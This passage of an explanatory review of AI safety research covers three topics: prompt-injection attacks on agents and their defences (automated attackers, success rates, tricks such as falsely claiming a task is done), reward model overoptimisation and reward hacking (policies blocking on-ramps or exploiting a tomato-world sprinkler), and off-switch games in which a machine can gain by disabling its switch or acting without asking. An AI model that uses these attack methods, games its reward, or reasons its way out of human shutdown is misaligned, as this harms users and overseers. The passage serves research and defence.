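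The held-out tests check more strictly whether the training generalises. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each area and everything involving coding agents. Some of the remaining failures are errors in the tests. In one of their examples, the rules forbid Unicode symbols, the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader marks that reply as a violation.

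GPT-5.6 resisted every replayed attack from the competition described in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and broke all 13. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the attacks were made against older models, and nobody had the chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. The other human test, based on a game in which players try to persuade a model to reveal a password, also used old attacks. GPT-5.6 did better on it than GPT-5.1.

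GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6 in the new exercise, so the result of under 4% is stronger evidence. GPT-Red also outperformed the human competitors in the same scenarios when both attacked GPT-5.1. But it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, the defended programs also beat the attackers they had trained against, but lost to new attackers trained against the finished programs. A similar test here would be to continue training GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, and then do the same with an attacker built outside OpenAI. The exercise left out the safeguards used in real products, though, so attacks may succeed less often in practice.

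### When a larger collection of attacks gave a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on more successful attacks gives a better defence. It ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

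They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks that neither copy had seen. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection on 47.5% of tasks and the other copy on 27.5%. The table also shows this comparison for a second model and for a simpler kind of training, in which the model imitates its own correct actions. The last column is for a third attacker that He and colleagues built.

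| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models but gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases. This evidence is limited, because the main comparison is 19 hijacked tasks against 11 and the other three differ by only one or two tasks out of 40. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the percentages reflect known weak spots rather than typical use. The experiment shows that counting successful attacks is a poor way to judge training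 data, but not that larger collections are generally worse. PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B.

He and colleagues think the attacks repeated one another. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning reward by reusing the trick on other tasks. Both attackers had a bonus for variety, but the bonus depended on wording, so RL-Hammer could earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. OpenAI had also reported that earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

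To measure repetition, He and colleagues had a language model describe the trick behind each successful attack, and then condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of basic strategies. A second language model graded how well the dictionary explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For RL-Hammer the score levelled off early, at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first stages of training. Their own attacker, PIPETTE, reached about 0.60. It earns an extra reward of

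$$r_{\text{cov}}=a\,(1-c),$$

where $a$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if not, and $c$ is the score for how well the current dictionary explains it. A successful attack with a known trick earns almost no bonus, whatever its wording.

The low hijacking rates in the last column fit this explanation, but PIPETTE's collection was also larger and sampled differently, so variety may not be the only cause. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that the automated testing of Google's Gemini 4 also rewards new manipulation techniques, although Google hasn't published how many kinds of technique it covers.

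The training method also affects usefulness. Imitation training on PISmith's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40.2% to 16.5%, so its low hijacking rate is partly due to it doing very little. Ordinary reinforcement learning also reduces usefulness, because it gives one score to a whole task. An agent that stops halfway gets the same zero as one that follows the attacker, although the two failures need opposite corrections.

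PIPETTE's own training method scores individual tokens. Because the developer knows where the injection is during training, the model can score its own output twice, once with a note to ignore the injection and once with a note to follow it. The method rewards tokens that are more likely with the first note and penalizes those that are more likely with the second. The model also learns to check before each action whether the text it has just read is meant to redirect it, and whether the action serves the user's request. With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before training.

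Against attackers that rewrote their injections up to about 250 times, the full method cut the success rate of genetic search from 70.0% to 5.0% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10.0% on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3.6-27B completed slightly fewer of the users' tasks under attack, 90.0% compared with 97.5% before.

These results can't be compared directly with SecPO's. The genetic search by He and colleagues succeeded against Meta-SecAlign on 12.5% of tasks, while Chen and colleagues' version succeeded on 89.1%, even though Meta-SecAlign was built on the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model in both tests. He and colleagues used a four-billion-parameter attacker and 248 tries on agent tasks, while Chen and colleagues allowed 800 tries on simpler text tasks. Even against the undefended model, the search by He and colleagues succeeded only 17.5% of the time, partly because that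 model is such a poor agent that it often fails to carry out anyone's instructions.

### High scores and persistent attackers

Recent models have very high scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the safety report, or system card, for the models that ChatGPT's paying and free users received in October. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks on the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% of indirect injections, while Luna resisted 99.79% and 95.80%. OpenAI tested both models with GPT-Red's methods, so these results, too, are against its own attacker.

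A score per attack doesn't answer the question of what happens when an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p$ = 1% and 100 attempts, this gives the 63% mentioned at the start (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Attacks resisted | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
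|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 34% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 97.13% | 25% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

By this calculation, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding against GPT-6 Sol after 24 indirect injections. Raising a score from 99% to 99.99% multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by about 100.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and this can make the estimate far too high. Fixed attacks on PIPETTE's version of Llama-8B succeeded 0.43% of the time on average. At that rate, the formula predicts a 66% chance of at least one success in 248 attempts, but the genetic search succeeded on only one task in 40. One reason is that failures cluster. All the successful fixed attacks on that model were of one kind out of five, the kind that imitates the markers between messages. For example, if 1% of tasks are always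 vulnerable and the rest never are, a hundred attempts at a random task still have only a 1% chance of producing any success.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts may start with almost no chance of success and end with a good one, as GPT-Red did when it revised its drafts. The 4% figure for GPT-5.6 accounts for some of this learning, because GPT-Red could try out its attacks on the model first. Single-attempt scores on a fixed list of attacks don't account for it. A more useful figure is the share of tasks on which an attacker succeeds within a stated number of tries, such as SecPO's 8.8% within 800 tries.

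An attacker who doesn't care which victim is fooled can send one email to many people. The expected number of successes is the number of agents times $p$, whether or not the attempts are independent. If a million agents each resist 97.13% of such emails, about 28,700 would follow the planted instruction. Most attackers write worse injections than GPT-Red, so the real number would probably be lower, but attackers could make up for this by copying a single good injection.

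Spreading an attack this widely makes it easier to notice, and a company can block a known email much faster than it can retrain a model. Developers can also limit what a hijacked agent can do. CaMeL, one of the systems He and colleagues tested, has the model write a plan from the user's request alone, before it reads anything untrusted, so a planted instruction can't add a new kind of action. On Qwen3-4B, CaMeL let through 1.71% of fixed attacks, compared with 0.48% for PIPETTE. It completed only 37% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 58% for PIPETTE, because many tasks depend on information the agent finds along the way.

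## Learned reward models and limits on how hard they are optimised

A reward model's errors can do harm even without an attacker, because training tends to lead the policy to exploit them. Developers therefore limit how far training can raise the reward model's score. To set that limit, they need to know how quickly a learned reward becomes unreliable as optimisation continues. Measuring this directly would take an enormous number of human judgements.

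To avoid the expense of human comparisons, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model to compare pairs of answers. They treated the score from this "gold" model, a six-billion-parameter model from Ouyang and colleagues, as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

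The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. This is reward model overoptimisation, a measured case of Goodhart's law.

### Picking the best of n answers

Gao and colleagues optimised the proxy score using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and a program returns the one that scores highest. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model, but a larger n still optimises the proxy score harder.

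They measured that pressure by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-n it is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This follows from ranking all possible answers by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The original model's answers are spread evenly over these ranks, with density 1, while the best of n has density $nu^{n-1}$ at rank $u$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, $\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ for the best of n is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.84 nats for 16 answers.

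Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, taking the best of 16 changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero.

Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

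Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. Both must be fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d=2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers. The gold scores below are in standard deviations above the original model's average.

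| Answers sampled | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

In this example, a million samples give an answer hardly better than 16 do. Taking too many samples wastes a lot of computation, and no one could tell from the proxy score.

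Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This successful prediction makes the curve more credible than one fitted after all the results were known. The curve for reinforcement learning probably fails close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimised harder before the gold score began to fall. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same effect, so a KL limit that suits one method may be badly wrong for the other.

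The amount of human data also matters, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for its effect, apart from a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which the proxies did little better than chance. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and found the highest gold score each proxy could reach.

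That peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Best-of-n has diminishing returns for a similar reason, since the best of $m$ normally distributed scores is only about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 35%. The theory also implies that the KL limit should grow in proportion to $\log M$. A lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks overoptimisation.

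The evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. With the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, while growth proportional to $M$ explained only 57.1%. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so their rule for the KL limit still needs to be tested in real training.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied these methods using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted the results from these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

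Overoptimisation can occur without sampling or training. Wahi describes a developer's automatic search for better prompts. One revision raised a judge's approval of the model's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the model was no more precise at finding defects.

All of the gold-model experiments probably understate part of the problem. A gold model and its proxies are all language models and may share errors, which the gold score would miss. It would also miss cases where people prefer an answer that only looks good.

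### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty builds the limit into the objective. Write $\lambda$ for its strength, since $\beta$ now belongs to the curves. The policy that maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, it multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

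Suppose the reference policy gives a dull answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and the good answer scores two points higher. The optimal policy then gives the good answer 14% of the time with $\lambda=5$, 45% with $\lambda=1$, and 86% with $\lambda=0.5$. An answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times needs a reward about $13.8\lambda$ higher than an ordinary answer's to become as likely as that answer. The penalty therefore blocks strange answers unless the reward model greatly overrates them.

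The KL penalty seems to help less than one might hope. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the original. With a stronger penalty, the policy stopped moving away sooner, much as it would if training ended early. At a given KL divergence, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but not measurably the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

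### When a few answers have enormous errors

The KL penalty can also fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while their true reward is no better than the reference policy's.

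A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the reference policy by giving absurdly overrated answers very rarely. Suppose the reward model overrates one in a million of the reference policy's answers by at least 1,000 points, and one in a trillion by at least a million points. Giving answers of the first kind 1% of the time would add about 10 points to the policy's average score, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.08 nats. Giving answers of the second kind just 0.001% of the time would also add about 10 points, but with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats, and nearly all the policy's answers would be exactly as good as before.

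This doesn't work with normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation is one point, an error of 1,000 points is so improbable that making it happen 1% of the time would require about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it and light-tailed, as normal errors are, weakening the penalty makes the true reward of the optimal policy grow without limit.

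They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed, though the results for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with a high score. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model, and its average score would have risen by only about 0.03 points. A policy therefore could not exploit these reward models while staying close to the original model.

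This suggests that the catastrophic case is unlikely for reward models like these two, but it doesn't show that the reassuring theorem applies to them. The theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. The falling gold scores also suggest this, since independent, normally distributed errors would slow the gain in true reward but never reverse it. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour long answers may score most of its training data accurately but overrate the very long answers that optimisation produces.

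Capping the reward, as Amodei and colleagues had suggested, rules out the catastrophic case. A pass-or-fail check has such a cap built in.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Their scores should be similar for familiar kinds of answer and differ for unfamiliar ones, so a large difference is a sign that the scores may be unreliable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Here is an invented example with three members and a variance penalty of 0.5.

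| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Padded, one member fooled | 5.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| Padded, all members fooled | 5.0, 4.8, 5.1 | 4.97 | 4.8 | 4.96 |

Averaging the scores lets one member's error determine the result. Both cautious rules avoid this, and the paper found that they reduced overoptimisation. But no rule for combining scores helps when every member makes the same error.

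In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members share mistakes, and that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that they also found ensembles worked better when each member was pretrained separately from scratch. Members that start from the same pretrained model are more likely to make the same mistakes, but pretraining each one separately is expensive.

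*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that even ensembles made by fine-tuning need extra memory and computation. *Scalable Ensembling* avoids most of this by having the reward models share one network, with a separate final layer for each, and it uses the lowest of their scores. But because the models share almost all their parameters, they may be less likely to disagree when their scores are unreliable.

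### Limiting the states an agent reaches

Staying close to the reference policy's answers is a sensible limit for a chatbot, but when an agent acts many times in a row, small changes in each action can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward counts the cost of insulin and whose true reward is the patient's health. If a policy gives slightly less insulin each time, its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

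Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy. They call a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy that has a lower true reward than the base policy.

One example is a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars influence the traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But the policy that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never got onto it.

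The definition suggests keeping the agent near the states where the correlation held. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less. The new objective is

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^{2}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})},\qquad \chi^{2}=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right],$$

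where $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the average proxy reward. KL uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, whereas the chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. If a policy visits a state 100 times as often as the base policy, that state contributes 4.6 to the KL average and 99 to the chi-squared one. Both of the policies that cheated the KL penalty with rare, overrated answers have a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so this penalty doesn't vanish as KL does. Even heavier tails could still defeat it.

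Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. The bound depends on the gain in proxy reward, the correlation and this divergence. Computing the divergence exactly is infeasible in a large environment, so they train an extra network to tell the two policies' states apart and estimate the ratio from its output.

They tested the penalty in five environments. In the tomato world, a robot waters plants but also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the plants look watered. In the chatbot task, a larger reward model provides the true reward. The table gives each method's true rewards at its best penalty strength; higher is better.

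| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

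Every policy trained without a penalty performed much worse than the base policy. In the insulin task, the chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the KL penalty achieved none. In the pandemic simulation, even the chi-squared penalty achieved only 11%. The chatbot gives one answer and stops, so penalising states is the same as penalising answers. The chi-squared penalty's small advantage over KL there comes only from its formula.

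These results are best cases, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strengths by looking at the true reward, which a developer who needs a proxy can't do.

### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy. In April 2026, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proposed training against the worst of them:

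$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R\in\mathcal{R}_r}\ J(\pi,R).$$

The set $\mathcal{R}_r$ contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ under the reference policy. The approach uses the min-max idea from adversarial training, with reward functions in place of altered images.

The inner problem has an exact solution, so training needs no separate attacker. Any reward in the set consists of $r$ parts proxy and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ parts something uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, the second part is lowest wherever the policy goes more often than the reference policy. If $P$ is the policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's, the objective becomes

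$$rP-\sqrt{1-r^{2}}\,\sqrt{\chi^{2}-P^{2}}.$$

Suppose a policy has $P=2$ and $\chi^2=9$. Its worst-case true reward is 0.83 standard deviations above the reference policy's if $r=0.9$, but 1.25 standard deviations below it if $r=0.4$. Whether the policy looks like an improvement or a risk therefore depends on how far one trusts the proxy.

Liu and colleagues used the same five environments and reran Laidlaw and colleagues' method for comparison. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero, and exclude states the reference policy never reached.

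| Environment | True reward, reference policy | True reward, chi-squared penalty | True reward, max-min | Worst case, chi-squared penalty | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato world | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
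| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min training improved the worst case in all five environments, sometimes enormously, but gave a lower true reward than the older method in three of them. It gave a higher true reward in the other two, pandemic and insulin, but most of that gain probably came from better estimates of the ratios. For max-min, Liu and colleagues also spent longer training the network that estimates the ratios. When they made the same change to the older method, its true reward was almost identical to max-min's, at −11.06 on the pandemic and −48.3 on insulin.

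The worst cases are also still negative, so the method can't guarantee an improvement over the reference policy in any of the five environments. A narrower version does better by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. Liu and colleagues tried it in two environments, and its worst case was positive in both, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. The worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when they allowed features that appear in the true reward but not in the proxy, so the guarantee depends on someone having listed the right features.

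Developers also have to choose $r$. In the tomato world, training with $r=0.4$ gave a true reward of 8.24, but $r=0.1$ gave 0.13 and $r=0.7$ gave 0.16, both far below the reference policy's 5.96. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, or estimating $r$ from a sample of states whose true reward is known.

On the chatbot task, an ensemble reached the highest proxy reward of the methods compared, but its true reward was 16.12, hardly above the reference policy's 15.97.

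### What developers use, and what it costs

Of these limits, only the KL penalty is in common use. Wang and colleagues present it as part of standard training on human feedback, and Aouad and colleagues call a limit on divergence the consensus recipe. These are researchers' descriptions of general practice, and a particular company may train its newest model differently. The evidence for the chi-squared penalty and max-min training comes from simulators and small language models.

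The KL penalty is popular because it needs little extra computation. The program already has the probabilities it needs, whereas an ensemble needs several reward models and the chi-squared penalty needs an extra network for agents that act over many steps. The main drawback of the KL penalty is lost improvement. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *IR³* that such penalties often make the trained model worse than it could be, because they block useful changes along with harmful ones. In the invented best-of-n example, a developer who stops at 16 answers gives up about a fifth of the possible gain. That loss may be acceptable when nobody knows where the peak is.

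Beigi and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by repairing the reward. They compare a model's answers before and after training to reconstruct what it was rewarded for. They then split the reconstructed reward into readable features and remove or penalise those linked to known kinds of hacking. They report less hacking, with the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level. The method needs examples of the hacking it is meant to remove, so it can't replace a general limit on how hard the reward is optimised.

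Another option is to collect new human comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score under reinforcement learning. This assumes that each round behaves like the first, which can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Each round also requires more human judgements, which the reward model was supposed to save.

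## Assistants that are uncertain about what people want

A KL penalty or a cautious ensemble limits the harm a wrong reward does during training, but the finished policy then acts without accounting for uncertainty about what people want. In another approach, the system assigns probabilities to many possible rewards and, while it operates, updates them from what people do, write or say.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan introduced this approach in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Both try to maximise the expected total reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward at each step as a function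 of the state, both players' actions and $\theta$, which describes what the person wants. The machine's policy can use everything that has happened so far, but not $\theta$.

This objective makes questions worthwhile without a separate reward for asking them. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that its user wants tea and a 30% chance that they want coffee. The right drink scores 10, the wrong one scores −5, and asking first subtracts 1. Guessing tea scores 5.5 on average, while asking scores 9. If the chance of tea were 95%, guessing would score 9.25 on average, so the assistant should make tea without asking.

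When an assistant is trained on human comparisons, people usually judge one answer at a time, which discourages the assistant from asking questions. This training also rewards answers that only look good. In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person, because its score depends on the person's actual preferences, $\theta$, rather than on a supervisor's approval. Nobody can observe $\theta$ directly in a real person, so training needs simulated people whose $\theta$ the program has chosen, and the result depends on how closely they resemble real people.

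### A written reward as evidence

Designers also reveal what they want when they write a reward, even if they get it partly wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward on a grid map of dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, and may drive through it if it takes her reward literally.

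Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour on the map they had in mind. With $\tilde w$ for the weights Alice wrote and $w^*$ for the true ones,

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right).$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses on route $\xi$, the average is over the routes that $\tilde w$ produces on the training map, and $\beta$ sets how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule turns this into probabilities for $w^*$. The training map has no lava, so every possible weight for lava explains Alice's choice equally well. Her choice makes the weights on dirt and grass more certain but leaves the weight on lava as uncertain as before.

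Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the robot's reward and each step subtracts 1. The straight route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes six.

| Value of the lava square | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| −5 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

A robot that maximises the average reward drives through the lava, just as it would if it had no doubts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of a sample of possible rewards, much as a cautious ensemble uses its lowest score. The worst case is 1 for the straight route and 4 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

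With this approach, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a ready-made label for each terrain. The approach also worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava. All methods did worse when Alice based her reward on a classifier that had not been trained on lava, because the classifier sometimes classified lava as the target.

The robot is cautious about everything new, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Asking Alice would be better, but the experiments didn't include that. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that contains something close to the true one, and it assumes that designers' errors are random. The experiments don't test that assumption because no real designers took part.

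### Why uncertainty can protect an off switch

A machine with a fixed reward usually gets less reward if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when uncertainty about what people want removes that reason. In the game, the machine can act immediately and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

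Suppose the machine calculates that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The person knows which value is correct.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 if the person makes no errors, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Waiting is best because the person's decision gives the machine new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Even a machine that assigns 99% probability to one outcome gains a little by waiting.

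Real people make errors. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $p$, waiting is worth

$$0.8(1-p)(10)+0.2\,p\,(-20)=8-12p.$$

An error rate of 10% lowers the value of waiting to 6.8. If the error rate is above one third, waiting is worth less than 4, so the machine does better by disabling the switch and acting.

The original paper uses a milder model of human error, in which people rarely make serious mistakes. The probability that they approve an action worth $U$ is $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more errors. With $\beta=10$, the person in the example wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but approves the bad one only 12% of the time, and waiting is still worth about 5.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of error, and finds that the machine's best choice depends on only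 five statistics.

If the machine is certain that an action is good, any chance of human error is a reason not to wait for a person's decision. That can be the right result. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

The result also requires that waiting does not reduce the payoff and that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. In the example, acting at once would be the best choice if the delay reduced the payoff by more than 4. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the second requirement in an example where an assistant has code for deleting some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

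| Operating system | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

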